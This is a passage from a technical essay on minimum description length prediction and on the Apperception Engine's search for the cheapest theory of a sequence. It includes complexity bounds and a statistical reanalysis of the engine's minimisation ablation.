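A second group of theorems does apply to sequences. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, study a predictor that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and gives probabilities for the next symbol. Each symbol may depend on all the earlier ones. The predictor has a finite or infinite list of theories, and each theory assigns probabilities to sequences and has a prior weight w. The main assumption is that the true source of the sequence is on the list.

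Poland and Hutter distinguish two ways to predict with MDL. The static predictor finds the theory with the shortest total description of the symbols so far and predicts with it. The dynamic predictor finds the shortest description of the sequence extended by each possible next symbol, then compares the results. The dynamic method needs a new search for every candidate symbol, so it is less common in practice. The engine, which finds one theory and runs it forward, is closer to the static kind.

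For both methods, they prove that the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1. They also prove that the expected squared difference between predicted and true probabilities, summed over the whole infinite sequence, is finite. The predictor can therefore be badly wrong only a finite number of times on average, but the bound doesn't determine when those times occur, and the error need not shrink steadily.

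The bound on the total is very large. *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to programs that only come close to the minimum, and restates the bound for the static predictor as 21/w. If the true source has a 20-bit description, w is 2^(−20) and the bound is about 22 million. Poland and Hutter show that exponential bounds like this can't be improved in general, even when every theory on the list is a coin with a fixed bias.

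### One theory or many

The bound is much smaller for a predictor that averages the predictions of all the theories, weighting each by its prior and by how well it has predicted so far. Solomonoff proved that the total expected error of this mixture is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true source. If the true source has a 20-bit description, the bound is about 14. The mixture's bound grows in proportion to the length of the true theory, while the bound for the single shortest theory doubles with each additional bit. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* draws the same contrast for coin flips.

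A simple case shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that the sequence has two symbols and no noise, that every theory makes definite predictions, and that the true theory is k bits long. A predictor that always uses the shortest unrefuted theory drops one theory after each mistake. Up to 2^k − 1 other theories may be as short as the true one or shorter, so this predictor can make up to 2^k − 1 mistakes. A second predictor takes a weighted vote of all the unrefuted theories, where a theory of n bits has weight 2^(−n). Each wrong vote eliminates theories that hold at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below the true theory's 2^(−k), so the vote can be wrong at most k times. If the true theory is 20 bits long, the second predictor makes at most 20 mistakes, while the first can make about a million.

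The mixture also represents uncertainty. Suppose a light has read "on" and then "off". A theory that starts with the light on and has the single rule that on becomes off is 3 atoms long, and it keeps the light off forever. The alternating theory is 5 atoms long. If each atom is treated as one bit for illustration, the theories' weights are 1/8 and 1/32. A mixture of the two then gives "off" a probability of 4/5 and "on" a probability of 1/5 for the third reading, whereas the shorter theory alone predicts "off" with certainty.

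But nobody can read a realistic mixture as an explanation. A reader could keep two theories in mind, but a realistic mixture contains every theory consistent with the data, including theories that posit different objects and contradict one another about the mechanism. The tutorial on MDL calls a mixture of decision trees, which sort cases into classes by a series of questions, "almost impossible to interpret". Someone who wants insight into the data needs a single tree. A mixture also takes a lot of computation. Evans and colleagues considered using one to recover earlier readings but decided against it because finding even one theory is already so computationally demanding.

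On this evidence, choosing a single short theory gives up some predictive accuracy for a theory that a person can examine. The loss may be smaller in practice than the exponential bound, which describes the worst case. If the leading theories all continue the sequence in the same way, as the engine's three theories of the two sensors do, the mixture and the single theory make the same prediction.

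### Whose language?

All these results depend on the language the theories are written in, and it is easy to choose a language that favours a particular theory. Any theory can be made the shortest by giving it the codeword 0 and putting a 1 in front of every other theory's old codeword. The Kraft condition still holds, the favoured theory now takes one bit, and every other theory is only one bit longer than before.

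The standard reply is that the choice matters only up to a constant. If U and V are two general-purpose programming languages, one can write an interpreter for V in U. Any program in V then also works in U with the interpreter attached, so for every object x

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of x in each language and c is the length of the interpreter. The constant is the same for every x, so it hardly matters for a record of a million symbols.

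The choice of language can matter a great deal for the engine. All of its inputs are under 300 bits, and the letter sequences average about 28 bits. An interpreter of a few hundred bits would be longer than any of them, so changing the language could reverse the ranking of theories for every sequence in the experiments. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the engine's language, because it isn't general-purpose. Every trace ends in a loop, so no theory can generate groups of letters that keep growing forever.

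Guimerà and Sales-Pardo instead reply that data eventually outweigh the prior. The prior contributes a fixed number of bits, while the term for the data grows with every observation, so any two languages that can express the true theory will eventually lead to the same result. This argument, too, applies to long records, and fourteen readings from two sensors are unlikely to be enough to outweigh the prior.

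A better defence for short sequences is to fix the language before seeing the data. The bound on the number of examples holds for any language chosen in advance, however odd. Yang and colleagues calculate that making a language's finite set of possible rules a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to the length used in the bound. Those 20 bits matter little to a learner with thousands of examples, but they are most of the information in an average letter sequence.

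The remaining option is to treat the language as an assumption and defend it. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo do this openly. Their prior reflects how often each mathematical operator occurs in a collection of published formulas, so a formula has a shorter description length if it resembles those scientists have found useful. The engine's language also contains assumptions about the world, such as the frame axiom and the ban on rules about individual objects. When its shortest theory predicts well, this is partly due to those assumptions, not just to the theory's shortness.

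### Does simplicity bring accuracy?

In 1999, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos distinguished two claims that are both often called Occam's razor. He accepted the claim that if two models predict new data equally well, the simpler is preferable because simplicity is desirable in itself. He rejected the claim that if two models fit the training data equally well, the simpler will probably predict new data better.

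The proof of the bound on examples gives his objection some support. It relies on the lengths of the codewords and on their being fixed in advance, but it doesn't rely on theories with short codewords being simple. A designer could assign the shortest codewords to a few very elaborate theories, and those theories would then receive the strongest guarantee. The derivation from Bayes' rule has a similar gap. It shows that the shortest theory is the most probable if shorter theories are more probable to begin with, so it can't be evidence that they are.

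*Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* describes cases where a preference for short encodings can keep a learner from predicting better. A decision tree may classify every training case correctly and still make doubtful predictions in a region with few cases. Cases in neighbouring regions may be evidence that another branch would improve those predictions. The branch makes the tree longer without improving its fit to the training data, so neither MDL nor MML with its usual prior would add it. A prior that took neighbouring cases into account could justify the branch, but it would no longer be a preference for short trees.

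One argument for preferring short theories doesn't assume its conclusion. There are infinitely many possible theories but only finitely many of any given length in bits, and their prior probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Any prior must therefore give theories less probability, on average, as they get longer. A prior can assign short codewords to a few elaborate theories, but nearly all the rest must still have long ones. This argument rules out a general preference for complexity. But it applies only to averages over very large numbers of theories, and gives no reason to expect a theory of 12 atoms to predict better than a particular rival of 15.

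## How the cheapest theory is searched for and why that is hard

The Apperception Engine searches for the cheapest theory of a sequence because it has no formula that gives it directly. Evans and colleagues describe this as an anytime search, meaning the engine keeps the best theory found so far and returns it when time runs out. In their experiments, the limit was four hours per sequence.

### Templates and the solver

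The engine divides the space of possible theories into templates. A template lists the kinds, objects, properties, relations and variables that a theory may use. It also limits the number of static rules, causal rules and conditions per rule. Each template therefore allows a finite but very large number of theories. For the cellular automata, Evans starts with a template that has eleven cells, the properties "on" and "off", one relation between cells and three variables. It allows two causal rules, no static rules and at most four conditions per rule. Later templates in the series raise these limits.

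The engine's general-purpose series has to vary the objects, the predicates (properties and relations), the variables and the three limits, and all six can grow indefinitely. A program that tried every number of objects first would never add a second relation. The engine therefore increases all six in turn, so it reaches any given template after finitely many steps. The series that Evans made for each domain only help the engine reach the useful templates sooner.

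For each template, the engine writes an answer-set program, a logic problem made up of facts, choices and conditions that a solution must meet. A solver called clingo takes this program and chooses the starting facts, the conditions and conclusion of each rule, and the constraints. One part of the program runs the chosen theory step by step, including the frame axiom. Other parts reject the theory if its trace misses a reading or fails a unity test. The last part consists of weak constraints, which a solution may break for a penalty. They add a penalty of one for every starting fact and every atom in a rule. The total is the theory's cost, and clingo looks for the solution with the lowest cost.

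The program runs each theory only to the last step of the record, but by definition a unified theory must satisfy the constraints at every later step as well. A theory could therefore pass the solver's checks and break a constraint soon after the record ends.

When clingo returns a theory, the engine keeps it only if its cost is strictly lower than that of the stored theory. Then the engine moves on to the next template.

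### Why the engine keeps going after the first theory

The templates are ordered by complexity, but a later template can contain a cheaper theory than an earlier one. For Rule 110, the two-rule theory that Evans and colleagues print is cheaper than the four-rule theory in their table of results, but one of its rules has five conditions. The first template for automata allows only four conditions per rule, so the engine cannot find the two-rule theory with that template. Allowing longer rules can shorten the whole theory. Allowing an extra object can also shorten it, as the unseen third sensor did in the ring theory of the two sensors.

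Evans and colleagues follow the engine through the two-sensor record. Its starting template has the sensors a and b, a grid to which both belong, one static rule, three causal rules and at most two conditions per rule. Each later template adds something, such as a variable, a property, another sensor or room for another condition. Many of these templates contain no theory that fits. The first success comes with two invented properties, p1 and p2, and four rules:

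- A sensor with p2 is on.
- A sensor with p2 has p1 at the next step.
- A sensor that has p1 and is on goes off at the next step.
- A sensor that has p1 and is off has p2 at the next step.

The engine later finds a theory with a third sensor and a relation that gives each sensor one neighbour, so that the three form a ring. It has two rules:

- If a sensor is off, its neighbour is on.
- If a sensor is on and its neighbour is off, the sensor goes off at the next step.

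Both theories have an atom count of 15. Running them by hand gives the same readings for a and b at every step, and these match the whole record. The longer search found a different explanation but not a smaller one. Under the procedure in Evans's thesis, the engine would discard the ring because its atom count isn't lower than the stored theory's. When theories from different templates tie, the order of the templates determines which mechanism the user reads. When the tie is within one template, clingo picks one of the solutions with the lowest count.

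Neither of these theories is the cheapest in its template. In the first, a sensor with p2 is always on, so any sensor that is off must have p1. The last rule can therefore drop the condition about p1, which brings the cost down to 14. In the ring, only one of the three sensors is off at any step, so a sensor whose neighbour is off must itself be on. The second rule can therefore drop the condition that the sensor is on, which brings the ring's cost down to 14 as well. Both shortened theories generate the same traces as the originals. Without the grid, the shortened ring costs 11, one less than the ring that Evans and colleagues wrote by hand.

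This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the solver is guaranteed to find the global minimum. The guarantee applies only if the solver finishes its work on a template. If it is interrupted while still improving its answer, it could leave superfluous conditions like these, but the paper doesn't say whether this happened. In any case, the engine may return a theory that the solver hasn't proved to be the cheapest.

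### Finding a theory and proving it cheapest

Evans and colleagues use two classes from complexity theory to describe the difficulty. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding a theory that fits, within one template, is in NP because a computer can check a proposed theory this quickly by running it, comparing the trace with the readings and testing the unity conditions. Finding the theory may take far longer. For the hardest problems in NP, every known method needs a time that grows exponentially in the worst case.

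Proving that a theory of 14 atoms is the cheapest requires showing that no theory of 13 atoms or fewer fits, and there is no single object one could check to settle this. Evans and colleagues place the search for the cheapest theory in a larger class, Σ2P, whose problems ask whether there is some x such that a quickly checkable statement holds for every y. Here x is a theory that fits, and the statement is that y is not a cheaper theory that also fits.

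Membership in Σ2P sets an upper limit on the difficulty, and other results suggest this limit is loose. *Unit Testing in ASP Revisited* (2024) cites a result on a closely related problem, deciding whether an optimal solution has a given cost. The result places this problem in the class Δ2P for a group of programs that includes those without disjunctive conclusions ("p or q"). *The DLV System for Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, which describes another answer-set solver, gives the same class for reasoning with weak constraints when the program lacks full disjunction. The engine's programs are of this simpler type.

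A problem is in Δ2P if an ordinary computer could solve it quickly with an oracle that instantly answers any question in NP. Such an oracle is enough to find the cheapest theory. If the engine already has a theory of cost 16, it can query the oracle on whether any theory of cost 8 or less fits, then 4 or 12 depending on the answer, and so on. This finds the exact minimum in four queries. Without an oracle, each answer of "no" may require an exhaustive search.

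These classes describe the worst case, so they don't predict how long a particular sequence will take. They also measure time against the size of the program after clingo has replaced the variables with objects, which can make the program enormous.

### How the problem grows

A substitution assigns an object to each variable. With two sensors and the variables X and Y there are four substitutions, because each variable can stand for a or b. In general, the number of substitutions is at most

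|O|^|V|

where |O| is the number of objects and |V| is the number of variables. For eleven cells and three variables this is 11³ = 1,331. One more variable raises it to 14,641.

The solver has to consider every rule under every substitution at every time step. Evans and colleagues estimate the number of atoms in the most expensive parts of the resulting program as

5 × S × N × U × t

where S is the number of substitutions, N is the number of rules allowed, U is the number of different atoms that can be written with variables, and t is the number of steps. The first template for automata has two properties, one relation and three variables, so U is 2 × 3 + 3² = 15. With two rules and ten steps, the estimate is about 2 million atoms. A fourth variable raises U to 24 and the estimate to about 35 million.

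The number of candidate theories is much larger still. There are 1,941 ways to choose up to four conditions from 15 atoms. Combining each choice with 15 possible conclusions gives 29,115 rules, and hence about 424 million pairs of rules. The engine also has to work out which cells are neighbours, since the input doesn't include this. If each of the eleven cells has exactly one neighbour on its right, there are 11¹¹, or about 285 billion, possible arrangements. Together these give about 10²⁰ combinations, which would take nearly 4,000 years to test one by one at a billion a second. A solver is practical only because it can rule out large groups of candidates at once.

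Evans and colleagues reduced the work further by using the kinds of objects to exclude meaningless atoms and by skipping theories that differ from others only in the names of their variables or the order of their rules. Adding constraints that follow logically from the others cut the solving time by about 30 per cent. Evans also reports that translating the theory's constraints directly into the solver's language, instead of interpreting them, gave a roughly tenfold speed-up. He ran clingo with its default settings and thought that other settings might make it considerably faster.

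He compared the engine with ILASP, a general rule learner that also uses answer-set programming. ILASP writes out every possible rule separately, whereas the engine starts with a few empty rules that the solver fills in. For one automaton with two cells, ILASP's program took up 60.7 megabytes after substitution, compared with 0.6 for the engine's. With eleven cells, the figures were 6,464 and 83 megabytes. ILASP ran out of memory on the automata, the music and the letter sequences.

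The engine's own memory use varied a great deal from domain to domain:

| Domain | Number of tasks | Mean input, in bits | Mean memory, in megabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata | 256 | 154.0 | 473 |
| Rhythms and tunes | 30 | 214.4 | 2,173 |
| Letter sequences | 30 | 28.4 | 3,768 |
| Light and touch sensors combined | 20 | 266.0 | 1,003 |
| Objects that pass out of sight | 20 | 109.2 | 604 |

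The letter sequences have by far the shortest inputs but use the most memory. Memory use depends more on the size of the theory needed to explain the input than on the input's length. The program grows linearly with the number of time steps but exponentially with the number of variables.

The 2019 paper says these experiments ran on a standard Unix desktop. Evans's thesis instead mentions HTCondor, a system that distributes jobs across many computers. He warns that machines of different speeds may have reached different theories by the end of the four hours, so the result depends partly on the hardware.

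### Searching in order of size

A program that tries theories in order of size can stop at the first one that fits. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) introduced Popper, a rule learner that works this way. The user supplies facts that the finished program should derive and facts that it should not. Popper uses an answer-set solver to generate a candidate of a given size, then tests it against these facts. If the candidate fails to derive a required fact, adding conditions to its rules cannot help, so Popper excludes all more specific programs. If it derives a forbidden fact, Popper excludes all more general ones.

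When Popper runs out of candidates of one size, it allows one more atom. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) describes this as a search in order of increasing program size. The first program that fits is also the smallest, because Popper has already ruled out everything shorter. *Learning Higher-Order Programs without Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2021) restates the theorem that Popper will find an optimal program if the user-defined space contains one. According to *Parallel Constraint-Driven Inductive Logic Programming* (2021), the guarantee holds when every candidate is certain to finish running, as Datalog programs are. It doesn't cover programs that exceed the user's limits on variables or rules.

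A certificate also applies only to the measure that the learner minimises. *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* (2025) presents an algorithm with guaranteed minimality for rules that carry degrees of certainty, but it minimises the number of rules. The choice of measure could change which theory is chosen. Of the three theories that Evans and colleagues wrote for the two sensors, the one with moving sensors has three rules and the state machine has six, but the state machine has fewer atoms, 16 against 17.

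The engine could in principle also search in order of cost. If a theory may invent only objects and predicates that appear in its atoms, there are finitely many theories of any given cost, apart from differences in naming, and the engine can run each of them to the end of the record. It could then prove which theory is cheapest in the whole language, not just within one template, but it would have nothing to return until it had excluded every cheaper theory. The template search often finds a usable theory much earlier, but it can never prove that a theory is the cheapest overall, because there is always another template.

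### The shortest program in a general-purpose language

In a general-purpose programming language, even a search in order of size fails, because it can get stuck on a short program that never stops. No other method can always succeed either, because no program can work out, for every string of symbols, the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose such a program existed. We could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose shortest program is longer than a million bits. Such a string must exist, because only finitely many programs have a million bits or fewer. But the second program would itself need far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the string having no program that short.

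No general method can find the shortest program either, because its length could then be computed. A search can still lower the upper limit on that length by finding shorter programs, but there is in general no way to confirm that it has reached the minimum.

Leonid Levin described a search in 1973 that avoids getting stuck by rationing time. It proceeds in phases. In phase k, it runs every program of ℓ bits, for ℓ up to k, for 2^(k − ℓ) steps, so each extra bit halves a program's share. A program that needs τ steps finishes in the first phase for which k is at least

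ℓ + log₂ τ

Levin complexity minimises a program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. The first program the search finds that prints the sequence is within one bit of this minimum. That guarantees a good combination of length and speed, but a shorter, much slower program may still exist.

Levin search is also very slow for all but the shortest programs. If the programs form a prefix code, phase k takes at most 2^k steps, and all phases up to k together take fewer than 2^(k + 1). A 20-bit program that needs 1,024 steps finishes in phase 30, after at most about 2 billion steps. For a 40-bit program with the same running time, the limit is a million times higher. The theory that Evans and colleagues print for Hofstadter's theme song has 21 atoms. If each atom took, say, 4 bits, the theory would be 84 bits long, and the limit would be above 10²⁵ steps however fast the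 theory ran.

### Random changes and language models

Other systems give up the certificate to try to find good theories faster. Tomer Ullman, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum built one that learns rules by making random changes to a theory. One task was to explain family relations such as "father" and "grandfather" through a few underlying ones such as "parent" and "male". As Evans and colleagues describe it, the system alters a rule or a set of facts and compares the new theory with the old one. It accepts every improvement, but also some changes for the worse, because otherwise it would get stuck at the first theory that no small change can improve.

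The chance of accepting a worse theory depends on how much worse it is. If each extra atom halves a theory's probability and the fit stays the same, the standard rule accepts one extra atom half the time and three extra atoms one time in eight. This works well when good theories resemble one another. The state machine and the ring for the two sensors have almost no rules in common, so a search that changes one atom at a time would probably have to pass through many theories that fit badly to get from one to the other. Evans and colleagues, who were comparing such a search with their own system, say that it rarely finds the global minimum in practice. It is not guaranteed to find the minimum, because it keeps no record of which theories it has excluded.

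Language models can propose whole programs instead of small changes. The model writes candidate programs, an interpreter runs them against the sequence, and the system keeps the shortest one that fits. A model trained on human-written code can propose a long program without first trying all the shorter ones. Running the programs can prove only that they fit the record, so how well they predict has to be tested experimentally. Because the model only samples from the possible programs, it may miss a shorter one that fits.

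Someone who wants proof that a theory is the smallest possible within a chosen template can combine the two approaches. If the model proposes a theory of 14 atoms in a restricted language like the engine's, a solver can use that as an upper limit and search the template for a theory with fewer atoms. The solver then doesn't have to find a good theory itself, but it still has to rule out every theory of 13 atoms or fewer.

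## What happens to accuracy when cost is not minimised

Evans and colleagues used an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes, to measure how searching for the smallest theory affects predictive accuracy. They ran the Apperception Engine on three sets of tasks in the usual way, then ran it again so that it returned the first theory it found, whatever its size. *Making sense of sensory input* and *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* both report this experiment, with the same results, so the second paper is not a replication of the first.

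Without minimisation, the solver stops at the first theory that fits the readings and passes the unity tests, and the engine doesn't go on to later templates.

The templates are still tried in the same order, which already favours small theories. With the first template for cellular automata, a theory can cost at most 22 + (2 × 5) = 32, and the lowest possible cost is 23, so skipping minimisation can add at most nine atoms. The brute-force theory, which has a separate hidden state for every step, can't appear because it needs far more than the two rules allowed. The ablation therefore compares the lowest-cost theory with the first theory found by a search that starts with small ones. It doesn't test a system with no preference for short theories, which might do much worse.

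### The tasks and the score

The first set contains all 256 elementary cellular automata, each run on a ring of eleven cells. The states of a cell and its two neighbours can combine in eight ways, and each combination can turn the cell on or off, which gives 2⁸ = 256 rules. Every run started from the same state, with a single cell on. The engine had to predict all eleven cells at the last step.

The second set contains twenty drum rhythms and ten nursery tunes. A rhythm has three sensors, for bass drum, snare drum and hi-hat, and a tune has eight, one for each note from C to high C. Each sensor reads a loudness from 0 to 3. A note starts at 3 when someone plays it and then fades by one level per step. The engine had to predict the loudness at every sensor. The third set is the thirty letter sequences, for which the engine had to predict the next letter.

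A task counted as correct only if the engine got every withheld value right. Evans and colleagues chose this score because the sequences contain no noise, so there is a simplest theory to find. They wanted to know whether the engine had found it, and to give no credit to a system "fortunate enough to come close while misunderstanding the underlying dynamics".

The score is much stricter for some kinds of sequence than for others. A random guess would be right one time in 2,048 for an automaton, one in 65,536 for a tune and one in 64 for a rhythm. For letter sequences, Evans and colleagues put the chance at one in six. A wrong theory can therefore score quite easily on a letter sequence but almost never on a tune. The score also covers only one step, and two theories can agree on that step but differ on the next. A test that covered more steps might have shown a larger difference between the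 first theory and the lowest-cost one.

### The results

| Tasks | Accuracy with minimisation | Accuracy without | Tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 cellular automata | 97.3% | 96.7% | 249 with; no whole number without |
| 30 rhythms and tunes | 73.3% | 56.6% | 22 with, 17 without |
| 30 letter sequences | 76.7% | 73.3% | 23 with, 22 without |

Taking the first theory cost the engine five pieces of music and one letter sequence. On the automata it made hardly any difference.

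The 96.7 per cent doesn't match a whole number of correct automata, since 247 would be 96.5 per cent and 248 would be 96.9. Other figures from the ablations have the same problem. When the engine no longer checked that its theory fitted the readings, its accuracy was 3.0 per cent on the music and 4.6 per cent on the letters, and neither is a whole number of tasks out of thirty. Averaging over repeated runs would produce such figures, but Evans and colleagues don't explain them where they report them. The 17 and 22 in the last column are therefore reconstructions that assume each percentage comes from a single run.

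The same experiments also removed the unity conditions one at a time. Without conceptual unity, accuracy fell to 5.3 per cent on the automata, zero on the music and 6.7 per cent on the letters. Without constraints to remove them, old facts pile up until they carry no information. Cost minimisation has a small effect by comparison. Evans and colleagues tested whether the unity conditions and the minimisation are essential to the engine's performance. Only the music results give much support to the claim that minimisation is essential.

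Removing spatial unity, the requirement that relations connect all the objects, left accuracy on the music tasks unchanged at 73.3 per cent, but lowered it to 73.3 per cent on the letter tasks and to 95.7 per cent (245 tasks) on the automata. The engine still minimised cost in these runs, and it had more theories to choose from. If the solver finished, the theories it returned cannot have cost more than before, yet it got four fewer automata right. Evans and colleagues attribute this to theories that split the ring into unconnected clusters of cells, which generalise poorly. The result suggests that how well minimising cost works depends on the conditions that limit the candidate theories.

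### What thirty pieces of music can establish

With only thirty tasks, a gap of 17 percentage points could be due to chance. Suppose first that the two versions of the engine had been given different pieces, so that the results were independent samples. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions, then gives p = 0.28, above the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. If minimisation made no difference, a gap of five or more tasks in either direction would still occur in about 28 experiments out of a hundred. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 points in favour of the first theory to 40 points in favour of the lowest-cost one.

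In fact both versions worked on the same thirty pieces, and a paired test makes better use of that. It ignores the pieces on which the versions agree. If minimisation made no difference, each remaining piece would be as likely to favour one version as the other, like the toss of a coin. The result depends on how many pieces went each way, and the papers give only the totals:

| Right only with minimisation | Right only without | p (two-sided) |
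|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.18 |

All three rows give the same totals of 22 and 17. The first is the most favourable to minimisation, and even its p of 0.06 narrowly misses the 5 per cent level. One more lost piece, with none gained, would have lowered p to 0.03. A test for losses only, if chosen beforehand, would halve the 0.06. But music stands out here because it had the largest gap of three domains, and the largest of three gaps will tend to look impressive even if minimisation has no effect. Evans and colleagues used a paired test to compare the engine with simpler predictors but report none for the ablation.

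The effect may still be real. The best estimate is that the engine loses one piece in six when it takes the first theory it finds, which would matter to anyone who used it. Sixty pieces would probably have settled the question, because at the same rate the engine would lose ten, and ten losses with no gains gives p = 0.002. Repeating the run without minimisation would also have helped, since the first theory a solver finds can depend on chance details of its search, and these may explain some of the five losses.

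The small differences are also uncertain. For the letters, an interval calculated in the same way runs from 19 points in favour of the first theory to 25 in favour of the lowest-cost theory. The letter result is therefore compatible with a loss as big as the one in music, and is weak evidence that minimisation doesn't matter for letters. A one-in-six chance of guessing right would also hide part of any loss.

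The automata give the best evidence that the effect is small. The interval is about 3 points either side of a difference of 0.6, which rules out a loss as large as the one for music. But the calculation wrongly treats the 256 tasks as independent. Sixteen of the rules, including rule 0, switch every cell off after the first step and leave them off, so they produce the same readings. Many other rules come in mirror-image pairs. Since the runs start with one cell on and the engine has no information about which cells are neighbours, both rules in a pair give it the same task with the cells renamed. Counting duplicates once leaves fewer than 160 different tasks.

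Many of those tasks are also easy. Repeating the previous step gives the right answer for 29.2 per cent of the automata. Once an automaton has settled, any theory whose rules no longer change the cells will predict it correctly, even if the theory contains extra atoms. The lowest-cost theory therefore has little chance to outperform others on these tasks.

### Where the engine went wrong

The engine can fail by finding no theory within its limits of time and memory, or by finding one that predicts wrongly. With minimisation on, the failures divide as follows:

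| Tasks | Correct | Wrong prediction | No theory found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 cellular automata | 249 | 7 | 0 |
| 30 rhythms and tunes | 22 | 0 | 8 |
| 30 letter sequences | 23 | 3 | 4 |

In music, the full engine was right every time it found a theory, and its eight failures were all pieces for which it found none.

Evans and colleagues give no such breakdown for the runs without minimisation, but the way the engine searches allows a reasonable guess. Both versions go through the templates in the same order. If the full engine found a theory for a piece, the version without minimisation should have reached the first theory for that piece too, since it has less work to do. It is therefore unlikely to have run out of time on a piece that the full engine solved. On the lost pieces, it probably returned a theory that predicted wrongly. Those theories were probably longer than the ones that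 predicted correctly, because the full engine had the same templates and chose the lowest-cost theory it could find. Ties in cost are possible but unlikely to account for all five pieces.

On this reading, the first theory was right for 17 of the 22 pieces that the full engine could explain, and the lowest-cost theory was right for all 22. The figure of 17 could be slightly off, because the solver needs a little less memory without the part of the program that counts atoms, and it may have found a theory for one of the eight pieces that the full engine could not explain. If that theory predicted correctly, the first theory was right for 16 of the 22.

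The paper reports the larger loss in music but does not explain it. One plausible reason is that the theories for music are larger. In the samples that Evans and colleagues list, all from the full engine, the rules contain 1 to 20 atoms for the automata, 2 to 31 for the letters, and 15 to 60 for the music. A theory with sixteen rules has many conditions that can fit the record by accident.

The theory for *Twinkle Twinkle Little Star* has a rule that makes a note fade by one level when nobody is pressing it. It also has a "finger", an unseen object that moves from note to note and passes through several hidden states. A longer theory could add a condition to the fading rule, that the finger is in a particular state. If the finger happened to be in that state whenever a note faded in the record, the longer theory would fit every reading. But if the finger were in a different state at the withheld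 step, the theory would wrongly predict that a fading note keeps its loudness, because no rule would change it. One wrong sensor out of eight is enough to fail the task. Minimisation would have removed the extra condition, since the record can be explained without it.

Extra conditions don't always reduce accuracy. The superfluous ones in the engine's theories of the two sensors didn't change any predicted reading. With most of the automata and letter sequences, too, the first theory and the lowest-cost one may have differed in length but made the same prediction.

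If the size of the theories is the reason, the ablation may understate the value of minimisation for music. The eight pieces without a theory count as failures for both versions, and some of them probably need even larger theories than the mazurka. A faster solver or a longer time limit would bring them into the comparison.

Even with minimisation, the engine made ten wrong predictions on the automata and letters. For the seven automata, the correct rule can be written in the engine's language and fits any record the automaton generates, but the engine returned something else. In some of these cases a wrong theory may have had a lower cost than the right one, perhaps because a combination of neighbouring states first occurred at the withheld step, so the record contained no evidence about it. In others the engine may not have reached the right theory in time. A search that stopped earlier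 could have got some of these tasks right by luck, and the net figures would not show this.

### Reasons to minimise anyway

Evans and colleagues describe accuracy without minimisation as broadly comparable on the automata and letters but markedly worse on the music. They argue that short theories would be worth having even if accuracy were equal everywhere, because they are easier to read and transfer better. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* keeps the point about readability but leaves out transfer.

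The ablation measured neither. A transfer test would have been fairly simple for the automata. The experimenters could have kept the rules that each version found, started the ring from a different state and compared the predictions. This would also have been a harder test of accuracy than predicting a single withheld step, because many rules that happen to work from one starting state would fail from another.

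The account of the ablation gives only accuracies. It omits the sizes of the theories that the engine returned without minimisation, so we can't tell whether the first theory for a piece of music was typically two atoms longer than the lowest-cost theory or forty. If the difference was usually two atoms, the argument from readability would be weak, because few readers would notice. The account gives no running times either, although Evans and colleagues say that finding the lowest-cost theory is "significantly more expensive" than finding any unified theory. They report mean solution times with minimisation for two kinds of task that the ablation left out: 2.4 hours for combining light and touch sensors, and 2.3 hours for tracking objects that pass out of sight. Without the matching times for the first theory, we can't tell how much of that time was spent making theories shorter.

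They advise that users can skip the minimisation in domains where it makes little difference to accuracy, but this requires knowing which domains those are. The automata and the music both consist of short, noise-free sequences that follow exact rules, and a user could not have known from the readings beforehand that the first theory would suffice for one and lose a sixth of the tasks in the other.

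## Tests of short theories on noisy data and in program-writing systems

The ablation used sequences without errors. Real readings can be wrong, and a theory that has to fit all of them must then explain the errors as well. In Evans and colleagues' example of a sensor with a single stray q among its p's, the strict version of the Apperception Engine, which must fit every reading, needed a 10-atom theory with a hidden counter. Running that theory by hand, with c1, c2 and c3 as the counter's properties, gives this:

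| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden property | c1 | c2 | c3 | c3 | c3 |
| Reading | p | p | q | p | p |

Nothing changes after step 4, so the theory predicts p at every later step. The one-atom theory that the sensor always reads p makes the same prediction. In this example, requiring a perfect fit makes the theory ten times longer and leads to a false account of step 3, but it doesn't make the forecast worse.

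A stray reading does harm the forecast if it comes last. Suppose the record stopped after p, p, q. A theory with two starting facts and two rules can fit it by counting to step 3 and then changing the reading to q. The frame axiom then keeps q in place, and a return to p would take more atoms, so the lowest-cost theory predicts q at step 4. In the tolerant version, with β, the charge per mismatch, set to 1, "always p" has a cost of only 2, and it predicts p. Which prediction is right depends on whether the last reading was a mistake or the start of a real change, and three readings aren't enough to tell.

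The counter here uses one hidden property per step, so a theory needs 104 atoms to account for an error at step 50. By comparison, the longest set of rules that Evans and colleagues list for a piece of music has 60 atoms.

### The price of tolerating errors

Evans and colleagues compared the two versions on ten sequences, chosen because they were simple, free of noise and fairly quick for the engine to solve. They first varied how much of each sequence the engine was given. The strict version reached 100 per cent accuracy with sequences of length 10, while the tolerant version needed a length of about 30. They then extended the same sequences to 100 steps and mislabelled some of the readings at random. The strict version's accuracy fell to chance as soon as there were any errors, while the tolerant version was still 88 per cent accurate with 30 per cent of the sequence mislabelled.

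A light that alternates between on and off shows why both results are to be expected. The alternating theory costs 5 atoms, and the theory that the light is always on costs 1. The always-on theory gets about half of the readings wrong, whether or not some of them are mislabelled. The alternating theory gets only the mislabelled ones wrong. With n readings, a share e of them mislabelled and β at 1, the alternating theory is therefore cheaper on average when

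n × (1/2 − e) > 4

| Share mislabelled | Readings needed: more than |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 10% | 10 |
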